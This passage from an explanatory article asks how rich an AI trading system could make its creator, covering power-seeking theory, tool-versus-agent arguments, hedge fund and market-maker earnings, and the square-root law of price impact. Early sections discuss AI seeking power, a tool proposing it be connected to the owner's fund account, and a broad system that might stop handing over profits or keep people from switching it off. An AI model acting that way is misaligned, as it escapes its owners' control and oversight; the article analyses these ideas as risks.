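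In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He proves that, on some definitions of power, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. An agent that is content with most outcomes needs protection from the few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please needs the means to bring about the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts relatively little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and has other drawbacks. A trading machine normally starts out in that kind of world, among rivals, lenders and regulators.

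### Would a tool stay a tool?

Even if a trading system is too narrow to seek power, competition might lead its owner to broaden it. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool, like Google Maps. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, whereas an agent carries it out itself.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies that agents will outcompete tools, partly because human checks are slow. If human review takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the system's speed, and the system will lose to a firm that has no human review. Customers also prefer results to advice. In Gwern's example, nobody really wants excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds when they could have "a money pump".

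Gwern argues that agents will also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect. A trading agent could place small orders to find out how prices respond, while a tool would have to wait for someone else to place them. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds that a capable tool might recommend being turned into an agent. If asked for the best plan to enlarge a fund, it could count itself among the owner's most valuable resources and propose that the owner connect it to the fund's account.

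Trading supports Gwern's argument about speed, but it also shows that a system can be autonomous without being general. High-frequency trading programs place orders without human approval, yet they are among the narrowest systems in finance. Removing human approval makes such a program faster but does not broaden what it does. The pressure towards generality comes from trades that depend on understanding events. A system that can interpret a court judgment may beat one that has to wait for the share price to move, and one that can telephone the lawyers may do better still.

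Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed that AI could instead become very capable without becoming one all-purpose agent. Many separate systems would each provide a bounded service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and people would combine them. Professional trading already works somewhat like this, with separate programs for forecasting, sizing positions and placing orders. Together they may trade far better than any person, though none plans for the whole firm. Drexler does not deny that people will also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, another forum post, quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

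The economist Wim Naudé argues that systems confined to small, well-defined worlds pose little of the threat described in the paperclip thought experiment. Chess is such a world, because its rules determine every possible move. A market is only partly like that, because a trader can place only a few kinds of orders, but prices respond to wars, elections and lawsuits. A firm therefore always has a reason to give its system more information about the outside world. It can do so while still limiting the system's actions to trading, which is the most important restriction.

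### Who keeps the money?

The paperclip maximiser turns everyone into raw material, including the factory owner who switches it on, so its creator gains no power. Bostrom lists a separate danger, that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, which would require a machine that is obedient as well as capable.

A narrow trading system cannot withhold its profits from its creator, because it has no plans for them and no way to move money except by trading. If it earns $1 billion, its creator decides whether to spend the money on lobbyists, newspapers or more computers. The system needs only good forecasts and a way to trade on them to make its creator rich, whereas a machine that seized power for itself would have to make plans, act on them outside the market and keep people from switching it off. A creator who gave the system broader abilities might earn more,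 but would then have to worry that it might stop handing over the money.

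## How much have the most successful automated traders earned?

The closest real examples of a wealth-maximising trading machine are the hedge fund Medallion and the trading firms Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities. People run all four, but computers carry out most of their trades.

### Medallion

The Medallion fund belongs to Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, analysed its record in a 2019 paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?*, using the annual returns in Zuckerman's history of the firm. From 1988 to 2018 the returns before fees compounded at 63.3% a year, enough to turn $100 into $398.7 million. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the average annual return was 66% and the fund had no losing year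 before fees. Cornell told the magazine that he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it".

Renaissance keeps its methods secret, but its Medallion fund is known to borrow heavily to magnify the small edge on its trades. In 2014 a US Senate investigation found that contracts with two banks had given Renaissance leverage of up to 20 to 1. Even at 10 to 1, a 66% return on the fund's own money requires only a 6.6% return on its positions, before interest. LTCM had similar leverage, but its bets were far less independent of one another.

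The firm hires mainly scientists. Simons valued them because they are less likely to mistake a statistical fluke for a winning strategy, according to Harvard's *Renaissance Technologies*. The article puts Medallion's fees at 5% of assets and 44% of profits, compared with the 2% and 20% that hedge funds traditionally charge. If a $10 billion fund earns 66%, or $6.6 billion, the firm takes about $3.2 billion in fees and the investors keep $3.4 billion. Most of the investors are current and former Renaissance employees, so the fees largely move money from staff to the firm's owners.

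Renaissance also runs larger funds for outsiders, which have performed much worse than Medallion. In 2016 its Institutional Equities fund returned 21.5% and its Institutional Diversified Alpha fund 10.7%, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). Morningstar puts Medallion's return that year at 25% after fees, while Cornell puts it at 35.6%. The gap between Medallion and the outside funds was far wider in 2020, when Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the equities fund lost about a fifth of its value and the diversified fund about a third.

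The outside funds have had a better 2026. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that they were up 12.3% and 22.4% by the end of October. Hedge funds overall had gained about 8% on average by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds' 2026 gains dented by tech trades in July, JPMorgan says* (2026). The outside funds' results are good but far below Medallion's, even though the same firm runs all the funds.

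### The compounding puzzle

If $10 billion grew by 63.3% a year, it would become $1.35 trillion after ten years and $485 trillion after 22, which is roughly what all the world's households own. At about 34% a year, the return Medallion's investors keep after fees, reaching that total would take about 37 years. Medallion has been trading since 1988, so it has had enough time for such growth.

Renaissance keeps the fund at around $10 billion and pays out the profits, because larger trades would move prices too much. The fund therefore produces a steady income instead of growing exponentially, which is why it has not taken over the world's wealth. An investor who kept $100 in the fund for those 31 years and withdrew each year's gain would have collected about $2,050 before fees, compared with $398.7 million if the gains had been reinvested. A $10 billion fund that earns 66% a year and pays it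 all out makes $145 billion in 22 years.

That is still a lot of money for a firm with a few hundred employees. Simons was worth roughly $30 billion when he died in 2024, and a CFA Institute review of Zuckerman's book calls him arguably the world's most successful investor. Medallion is strong evidence that a trading system can make its creator rich. It is also evidence against unlimited growth, because its owners had every reason to reinvest at 63% if they could.

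### Jane Street and its rivals

Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities are mainly market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $50.00 and to sell it at $50.02. It earns two cents when one customer sells to it and another buys. If the price falls before the second customer arrives, it loses money, so it needs good short-term forecasts as well as fast computers.

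Jane Street earns the most. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) reports net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, 11% more than that of its nearest rival, the bank JPMorgan Chase. Net trading revenue is what a firm makes from trades, fees and commissions after subtracting trading losses but before paying its staff. Jane Street's profit for the first quarter of 2026 comes from IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. The figures below for its rivals come from The Business Times' *Citadel Securities nets record US$12 billion trading haul*, DAS INVESTMENT's *Citadel Securities verdient 4,3 Milliarden Dollar in drei Monaten* and Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue*. Reporters got most of the rivals' figures from anonymous sources.

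| Firm | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Profit, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | under $13 billion | $6.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.9 billion |

Both rivals did even better in the second quarter. Hudson River made $11.4 billion in revenue and $7.4 billion in profit, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities made $7.3 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in profit, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and Citadel Securities' more than tripled.

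The firms' forecasts probably did not improve that much in a year. War in Iran and large swings in AI shares made investors trade more, and market makers earn more when their customers want to trade quickly. The same systems would probably earn much less in a calmer year.

These firms' capital doesn't compound like the theoretical $100 invested in Medallion either. Citadel Securities made about $5.4 billion in profit in 2025 and ended the year with $21.8 billion of trading capital, a return of around 25%. In the first quarter of 2026 it paid out $1.25 billion, about two thirds of its profit.

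### Stakes in AI companies, and the loss of July 2026

Jane Street's record $39.6 billion for the year overstates what its trading systems earned, because it includes gains from the rising valuations of private companies. The firm owns stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, and counts changes in their value as trading revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, private investments contributed about $830 million, or 12% of the quarter's revenue, mostly from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025). A program that can only send orders to exchanges could not have bought Anthropic shares, because they were not listed on one.

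Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). It had invested in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on AI. The fund had borrowed heavily and lost 67% of its value that month.

Accounts of the loss differ. *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) attributes all of it to the fund. eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee* cites a more detailed Wall Street Journal estimate that the stake in the fund lost up to $7 billion and other AI shares lost the remaining $8 billion. The $7 billion figure is plausible, since the stake had been worth $10 billion and 67% of that is $6.7 billion. But the two amounts account for the whole loss without including Jane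 Street's losing bets on Asian shares, which Doherty and colleagues also report. According to IBTimes UK, some of those shares had nothing to do with AI, and the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it as the shares gradually fell.

None of these accounts attributes the July loss to the fastest trading programs. Turner Batty, a partner, wrote to staff that short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever". He had reason to reassure them, but the year's figures support him. By mid-August Jane Street had made more than $40 billion in 2026 even after the loss, so it must have made over $55 billion outside July. Part of that was an earlier gain on the Situational Awareness stake, and the July loss only erased that gain.

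Jane Street disclosed the loss to lenders while refinancing its debt, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses $15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July*, which relays a Financial Times report. The loss might otherwise have remained secret. eFinancialCareers notes that under the new loans, the firm will no longer have to publish its profits and losses.

### How big are these sums?

Jane Street's 2025 revenue of $39.6 billion is very large for a firm of 3,500 people, and many governments of smaller countries spend less in a year. But the US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so that revenue would cover its spending for only about two days. The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so the same revenue would have bought less than 0.04% of them.

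The biggest technology companies are also much larger than trading firms. According to Vested's *Full month reckoning*, Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $119.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That was more than ten times Hudson River's revenue for the same quarter. Alphabet also had a one-time gain of $98 billion that quarter. It plans to spend about $200 billion on equipment and buildings this year, five times Jane Street's record revenue.

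The traders' earnings look more impressive when compared with those of banks. Goldman Sachs had record net revenue of $20.3 billion from all its businesses in the second quarter, and Hudson River made more than half as much from trading alone. Jane Street's first-quarter profit was roughly equal to that of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley combined, according to CzechCrunch's *Vydělávají víc než obří banky, přitom nemají šéfa*.

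### How much do the machines do by themselves?

Jane Street is very different from a single machine with an owner. About 40 partners run it, without a chief executive. *Jane Street's UK pay* (McMurray, 2026) gives the firm's average pay for 2025 as $2.7 million, which for 3,500 people comes to about $9.5 billion, or nearly a quarter of its revenue. Such high pay suggests that the software needs a lot of help from staff, but it doesn't prove that they make most of the trading decisions, because some of the money may be meant to stop people taking the firm's secrets to a competitor.

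Citadel Securities is also partly an ordinary sales business. It handles more than a third of share trades by American private investors, and has hired bankers from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to help win large orders from institutions. Hudson River depends more heavily on automation. Its head of AI has said the firm will have dramatically more computing capacity next year.

Medallion is probably the closest of the four to a narrow AI, because its system weighs all its trades against one another and can cut positions automatically. Duprey (2026) credits the system Simons built with keeping the fund successful after his death (*The Greatest Fund Ever*). But scientists still have to improve the models and replace those that stop working, and Renaissance has never shown how the fund would perform without their work.

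A newer fund at Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. It had raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025*. Bridgewater's flagship fund gained 34% in the same year, but one year is too short to judge either fund, and they may have taken very different amounts of risk. An 11% gain on $5 billion is about $550 million, which is good for a new system but less than a tenth of what Medallion earns in a typical year before fees.

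### The failures are missing

These four are famous because they succeeded, so their results are a poor guide to what a new creator should expect. Other well-known quantitative funds earn much less than Medallion. In the first seven months of 2026, one of Two Sigma's funds gained 9%, one at Capital Fund Management gained 5.4% and one at Qube gained about 18%, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). Even this comparison leaves out funds that have closed, because they no longer report returns.

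Smaller trading firms can also lose much of their income when the rules change. Profit at the Indian business of Quadeye, one of India's biggest high-frequency traders, fell by 56% to $48 million in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Quadeye's global profit jump offsets slump in India options income*. Indian regulators had restricted options trading to protect small investors. They accuse Jane Street of manipulating prices in the same market.

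Medallion's run of 31 years without a loss is less remarkable than it looks. If every fund had a 75% chance of making money in any given year, mostly because markets tend to rise, about one in 7,500 would go that long without a loss by luck alone, and there have been many thousands of hedge funds. Medallion's average return of 66% is much harder to put down to luck, especially since it comes from so many separate trades.

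A list of the most successful traders can depend heavily on its date, as the fund Situational Awareness shows. On 24 July 2026 Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had returned 439% in the first half of the year, and suggested that it was a good time to add money. Six days later its banks began to demand more cash as security for their loans, and it had to sell its listed shares. An investor who put in $100 at New Year had $539 at the end of June and about $178 a month later, while one who put in $100 at the start of July had $33 left at the end of the month. People chose the fund's investments, but borrowing would have magnified a machine's losses in the same way.

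A collapse like this can also make the surviving firms richer. Citadel, a hedge fund company that Ken Griffin founded and runs separately from Citadel Securities, bought the shares at a steep discount. Its equities fund gained 14.2% that month.

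## Why can a trading system not keep reinvesting its profits at the same return?

Renaissance pays out Medallion's profits because larger trades would move prices too much. Any trading system that keeps growing has the same problem. Researchers have measured how far large orders move prices, and we can use their results to estimate how much a given forecast can earn.

### How an order moves the price

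For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of current offers to buy and sell. Traders who can wait place limit orders, which state a quantity and a price. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, and the lowest price a seller offers is the ask. A trader who wants to buy immediately pays the ask. *Market impact in a latent order book* (Lemhadri, 2018) describes how a buy order larger than the quantity available at the ask uses up those offers and moves on to the next cheapest, as the airline order did on a tiny scale.

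Very little of a share is on offer at any one moment. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the most heavily traded shares in Tokyo, the quantity on offer at the best price is typically about 0.01% of the day's trading volume. For a share with $10 billion of daily trading, that is $1 million. A trader who wants to buy $100 million of it therefore splits the order, sends one piece, waits for other people to post new offers, and sends the next. In the Tokyo data, an order for 1% of the day's volume typically goes out in about ten pieces, two or three minutes apart.

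Splitting a large buy order into smaller pieces makes it cheaper, but each piece still pushes the price up a little, so the later pieces cost more. Lemhadri points out that without this effect on prices, all trading strategies "would be infinitely scalable".

### The square-root law

Researchers treat all the pieces as one order and measure how far the price moves, on average, between the first piece and the last. The result is the square-root law:

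impact = Y × volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Volatility here means the size of a typical daily price movement, and Y is a number near 1. An order for 1% of the daily volume moves the price by about 10% of its daily volatility, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. If the share typically moves 2% a day, the impact is 0.2%. The impact of a single order can't be seen, since the price moves much further for other reasons, but it shows up in averages over thousands of orders.

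Under this law, small orders cost more than traders once believed. Bouchaud (2022) writes in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* that traders in the 1980s thought an order for 2% of the day's volume might move the price by 0.01%. For a share with 2% volatility, the law gives a move of 0.28%. Bouchaud calls the crash of October 1987, in which automatic hedging programs sold heavily into a falling market, a wake-up call.

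Large orders cost less than they would if they moved the price in proportion to their size. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, and the first million shares of an order move it about six times as far as the tenth million. Trading more slowly makes little difference to the price impact. A week has about five times the volume of a day, but prices also move about √5 times as far in a week, and the two effects cancel out in the formula.

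The best evidence comes from Tokyo. Most earlier studies had used orders from a single fund or broker, but Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used the exchange's complete records from 2012 to 2019, which identify orders from the same trader. They estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size, where 0.5 would mean that impact grows with the square root of size and 1 would mean that it grows in proportion to size. Across 2,299 sets of stock data, the average was 0.489, with a standard error of 0.0015. Their method slightly underestimates the exponent, and correcting for this gave 0.500, give or take 0.002.

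The estimates for individual stocks had a standard deviation of 0.071. Chance alone would produce 0.062 even if every stock had an exponent of exactly one half. Sato and Kanazawa also measured the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders and got an average of 0.493, so the same law apparently applies even to traders with clever strategies.

The law also seems to hold for Apple shares, though the evidence is much weaker. Nasdaq's order records do not identify traders, so Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, had to guess which trades belonged to the same order. From 1,012 orders reconstructed this way, Vasaikar estimated an exponent of 0.50, but anything from 0.32 to 0.66 would fit the data. That range rules out impact proportional to order size, but little else. The estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for mixing up different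 traders' orders, compared with an average of 0.84 in Tokyo and Bouchaud's figure of about 0.5 for American shares.

The square-root law does not hold for orders of every size. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, examined 7.7 million orders from American institutions and found that it works fairly well between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. Below that range, impact is closer to being proportional to size. Above it, impact seems to level off or even fall, which would help a very large trader. But Bucci and colleagues set those orders aside, because people probably buy more when the price happens to be falling, which makes their impact look smaller than it is. Zarinelli, Treccani and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond the square root*, found that a logarithmic curve fits similar data better over a wider range. The square-root law is best treated as a good approximation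 for the orders that large funds usually send.

### The dispute over its cause

In economists' standard model, by Albert Kyle, a purchase moves the price because the buyer may have information that other traders lack. The model predicts that this impact is proportional to the size of the purchase, but in real markets it grows with the square root of the size. There was "no consensus" on why, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

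Maitrier and colleagues think information has little to do with it. They shuffled the traders' identities in the Tokyo data, so that pieces of unrelated people's orders counted as one large order. These artificial orders followed the same law as the real ones. If the market were responding to what a particular buyer knew, the shuffling should have changed the result.

Bouchaud favours a mechanical explanation called latent liquidity. Most potential sellers have a price in mind but place an order only when the market gets close to it. As a large buyer pushes the price up, more of these sellers appear, so each further dollar of buying moves the price less. A simulation also suggests that the square-root law depends on fresh offers arriving while an order is under way. In *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) built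 an artificial market with an exponent of 0.549. The exponent fell to 0.324 when traders stopped splitting their orders, and to 0.386 when the market makers who refill the order book were removed.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) derives the law from the fact that price changes are almost unpredictable. If someone's regular orders moved the price in a predictable pattern, other traders would exploit it until it disappeared. The impact must therefore build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

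Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that traders would have to work out which anonymous orders belong together, and they doubt that this is possible in any market. On one reading of Bonart's theory, a large order placed long after the trader's previous one should not follow the square-root law. Such orders from the three researchers' own hedge fund, Capital Fund Management, do seem to follow it, though the researchers are rechecking the data.

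This argument matters even to a creator who only wants to know what an order will cost, because Bonart's theory predicts a different law for traders with very good information.

### The best size for a trade

Suppose a system with an edge of e buys an amount Q of a share with daily volume V and volatility σ. The price rises as it buys, but the early pieces are cheaper than the late ones, so the average cost is less than the final impact. Under the square-root law it is exactly two thirds of it, because the average of √x between 0 and 1 is ⅔. Kurth, Eisler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, give the full calculation. The expected profit is then

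profit = Q × (e − ⅔ × Y × σ × √(Q/V))

Each additional dollar gains e but pays the price as it stands at that moment, which the system's earlier purchases have already raised. The additional dollar is worth spending as long as the impact so far is smaller than the edge. The system should therefore stop when the impact equals the edge, at

best size = V × (e / (Y × σ))²

At that point the average cost is two thirds of the edge, which leaves

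best profit = ⅓ × best size × e

*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model in which impact fades over time. For a forecast about the distant future, the best strategy loses two thirds of its edge to price impact and stops trading once impact has used up the whole edge.

Suppose a share has $10 billion of daily volume and 2% volatility, and Y is 1. With an edge of 0.2%, the most profitable order is 1% of the volume, or $100 million, and the expected profit is about $67,000. With an edge of 0.5%, the most profitable order is $625 million and the expected profit is about $1.04 million. The table shows results for the 0.2% edge at other order sizes.

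| Order | Final impact | Average cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 0.1% | 0.07% | $33,000 |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 0.13% | $67,000 |
| $225 million | 0.3% | 0.2% | nothing |
| $400 million | 0.4% | 0.27% | a loss of $267,000 |

The return starts to fall well before the stake reaches its most profitable size. Quadrupling the stake from $25 million to $100 million only doubles the profit. Above $225 million the system loses money on average, even though its forecast is just as good.

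A creator who underestimates Y can end up placing the losing order in the last row. If Y were 0.5, the best order would be $400 million and would earn $267,000. If the creator assumes Y is 0.5 but it is actually 1, the same order loses $267,000. Hey and colleagues similarly find that traders who overestimate their impact give up some profit, while those who underestimate it can lose money even when their forecasts are accurate.

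These figures ignore the cost of selling the shares. If selling costs as much as buying, the best order for the 0.2% edge shrinks to $25 million and the profit to about $17,000.

### What more money and better forecasts are worth

Once a trade has reached its best size, more capital adds nothing to it, so an account with $10 billion earns the same $67,000 from this forecast as one with $100 million. The larger account can put the rest of its money into other shares and forecasts, but each of those trades has a best size too. The sum of these sizes is the system's capacity. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) explains the limit through trading costs. If trading cost a fixed percentage, twice the money would always earn twice the profit and capacity would be unlimited, but impact raises the percentage as trades grow.

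Once a trading system reaches capacity, it earns a fixed number of dollars, so its percentage return falls as the account grows. If it can make at most $1 billion a year, that is a 100% return on $1 billion, 10% on $10 billion and 1% on $100 billion. With that limit, the account that turned $10,000 into nearly $10 trillion in forty years at 1% a week would reach only about $18 billion. Its owner could put the surplus into an index fund, but would earn the same return on it as everyone else who owns the fund.

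Better forecasts are worth far more than additional money. Substituting the best size into the profit formula gives

best profit = V × e³ / (3 × Y² × σ²)

so profit rises with the cube of the edge. Twice the edge justifies an order four times as large and earns twice as much on each dollar, which makes eight times the profit. This is why going from 0.2% to 0.5% multiplied the profit by almost 16.

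If the share goes up or down by exactly 2% every day, a system with a 0.2% edge is right on 55% of days, and one with a 0.5% edge on 62.5%. Both are well above Mercer's 50.75%, which gives an edge of only 0.03%. At that edge, the best order is about $2 million and the expected profit is $225, though these figures are rough because the order is below the range where the law is reliable. A fund with edges that small has to make an enormous number of trades.

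The cube rule is the best reason to think that a much better forecaster could become extremely rich, but it can't hold indefinitely. An edge of 1% would require an order of 25% of the day's volume, and nobody has good evidence about the impact of orders that large. If the system capped its order at 10% of the day's volume, it would earn $5.8 million instead of the $8.3 million given by the formula. A larger edge would then raise its profit on each dollar, but not the size of its order.

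Bonart's theory would weaken the rule further, because it predicts that impact becomes proportional to size when a trader's information is strong compared with the impact of the trades. The system should still stop when impact equals the edge, but its profit would rise with the square of the edge, so doubling the edge would quadruple profit. It is hard to test which rule applies to an exceptionally good forecaster, because most of the data come from ordinary ones.

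### Adding up a whole market

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the total profit available from trading all American shares. Trading averaged $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. It reached a record $1.29 trillion a day in June 2026, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), and Rosenblatt reported that it had fallen to $934 billion by August. Suppose trading is $1 trillion a day, every share has 2% volatility, and Y is 1. A system with an edge of 0.2% on every share would trade $10 billion a day and earn about $1.7 billion a year. With an edge of 0.5%, it would trade $62.5 billion a day and earn about $26 billion a year.

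Most of the assumptions behind these totals are generous: the system has a new forecast for every share on every trading day, every forecast has the same edge, selling is free, and no rival acts on the same forecasts. If selling costs as much as buying, the totals fall to about $0.4 billion and $6.6 billion. But the totals would be four times as large if Y were 0.5.

To earn $1 trillion a year from American shares, the system would need an edge of about 1.7%. In the example where shares move exactly 2% a day, it would have to be right on 92% of days. It would also have to account for about 70% of all trading, which is so far outside the range of the square-root law that the calculation is hardly reliable.

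Jane Street's $39.6 billion of revenue in 2025 exceeded all but the most optimistic of these totals. The firm trades in many markets besides American shares. It also earns money as a market maker, charging others to trade immediately, whereas the formula describes a trader who pays to do so. The totals are therefore a guide to what forecasting American share prices could earn, not a limit on a trading firm's total earnings.

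### Whose money is it?

All investors can gain when share prices rise, but nobody can do better than the market unless somebody else does worse. The economist William Sharpe set out the arithmetic in 1991, in a passage quoted in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018). Passive investors, such as index funds, hold every share in proportion to its value and so earn the market's return before costs. Active investors hold the remaining shares, so their average return must be the same before costs and lower after costs.

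Suppose the market rises 8% and a trading system manages a tenth of all active money. If the system earns 17%, the other nine tenths earn 7% on average. The system's nine points above the market come from the other active investors, who fall one point short of the market on nine times as much money.

Pedersen objects that Sharpe's argument holds only if the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and indexes add and drop companies, so even passive investors have to trade. Active managers can profit from those trades, and as a group they can be worth some of their fees. Passive investors are therefore a second source of income for a trading system, but only when they trade.

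Many other people trade for reasons unrelated to a forecast. A pension fund sells shares to pay pensions, and an airline buys oil contracts to protect itself against rising fuel prices. They may lose a little to a better-informed trader and still be satisfied, because they got what they needed. Others trade because they wrongly think they can predict prices. Economists often call both groups noise traders. Bouchaud notes that in the standard models, market makers could not break even without them, and the market would stop working.

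Investors pay a lot for a chance of beating the market. *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), by Kenneth French, a finance professor at Dartmouth College, compares the fees and trading costs they paid with what they would have paid if everyone had invested passively. The difference averaged 0.67% of the American stock market's value a year between 1980 and 2006. For a market worth $60 trillion, that would be about $400 billion a year, although many fees have fallen since. Most of this money goes to fund managers whether or not their forecasts are right, so a trading program cannot simply win it.

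The fastest traders compete for a much smaller sum. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races in which several firms try to trade at an outdated price before the trader who posted it can withdraw it. They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts, which ordinary trading data leave out. They found about one race a minute for each large British share. The winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made very little on each race. They estimated that winnings across the world's stock markets total about $5 billion a year. A machine that won every race would make its creator very rich, but it would earn less than Medallion does in a typical year before fees.

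### Why prices are never perfectly right

A trading system profits from wrong prices, and its own trades help to correct them. If a share is worth 0.5% more than its price, the system makes the most money by buying until the price has risen by 0.5%, which removes the error. Part of the correction may not last, since Zarinelli and colleagues found that after an order ends, its effect on the price falls on average to about two thirds of its peak. But if the same error keeps recurring, the system will keep trading on it, rivals may notice it too, and the price will adjust earlier each time. The pattern the system learned will then be weaker in new data.

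Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why this process cannot remove every error. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected everything it could discover, nobody could earn back that cost. People would then stop doing research, and prices would stop reflecting what it could discover. Markets therefore settle where prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

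The capacity formula gives a rough idea of how large a pricing error can go uncorrected. Suppose it costs $1 million to find one error in the price of the share with $10 billion of daily trading. An error of 0.2% earns only $67,000, so traders will leave it alone. An error of 0.5% earns $1.04 million, which just covers the research, so smaller errors will survive. In the formula, profit grows with the cube of the error, so if AI made the research a thousand times cheaper, the smallest error worth correcting would be only ten times smaller, at about 0.05%.

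Cheaper research may not help a system's creator if competitors' costs fall too, because competition then removes the larger errors and leaves less profit for each trader. If only one firm's costs fall, it can correct errors that nobody else can afford to look for, and it keeps the profit until others catch up.

Profitable patterns disappear, though not always because too many people use them. Trend followers buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling. Kurth and colleagues tested this strategy on about 100 futures contracts, which are agreements to trade something later at a price fixed now. They measured its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its volatility. The fastest version's ratio fell from 0.84 in 1995–2009 to 0.12 in 2009–2025, with a margin of error of about 0.25 on each figure. The slowest version's ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.40.

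Kurth and colleagues calculate that market impact, the most obvious explanation, would have lowered the ratio by only about 0.1. The fast strategy also stopped working in tests that ignored trading costs, so the pattern itself had weakened. They think trend followers had partly created the trends, because their buying pushed up prices that were already rising. After 2008, high-frequency market makers began to withdraw their offers when they saw such predictable buying, and this broke the cycle in many markets. If this is right, some predictors help to sustain the pattern they profit from, and that pattern can disappear when other traders change their behaviour.

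New pricing errors keep replacing the old ones. Companies publish results, governments change policies and wars begin, and people need time to work out what each event means for prices. Trading also moves prices when there is no news. Bouchaud discusses an estimate by economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that each dollar investors put into a company's shares raises its total value by about a dollar. For the stock market as a whole, the effect is about five dollars. If savers move $1 billion from bonds into shares, the market may gain $5 billion in value even though no company's prospects have improved.

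Such errors can be large, but they are hard to exploit because nobody knows exactly what a share is worth. Bouchaud cites the economist Fischer Black, who thought that even a good estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. A system that bets on a correction may have to wait for years, and if it has borrowed money, its lenders may not let it wait. Small errors that disappear within days are safer to trade on, but a system can invest only a little money in them profitably. The number that appear each year depends on the news and on other people's trading, not on how much money the system has to invest.

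## Do current AI models give their users an edge in markets?

A language model can read an airline's accounts and all the recent news about it in seconds, and some brokers already let customers hand their trading to one. Researchers and companies have tested many trading agents built on these models, using past prices, live prices and real money. Most lost money or earned roughly what their market exposure alone would have earned.

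### Look-ahead bias

The usual way to test a trading strategy is a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past prices. The result is misleading if the strategy uses information that nobody had at the time, an error called look-ahead bias. Language models are especially prone to this error because their training data includes accounts of past events. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* notes that a model tested on March 2020 has already been trained on text about what happened that month.

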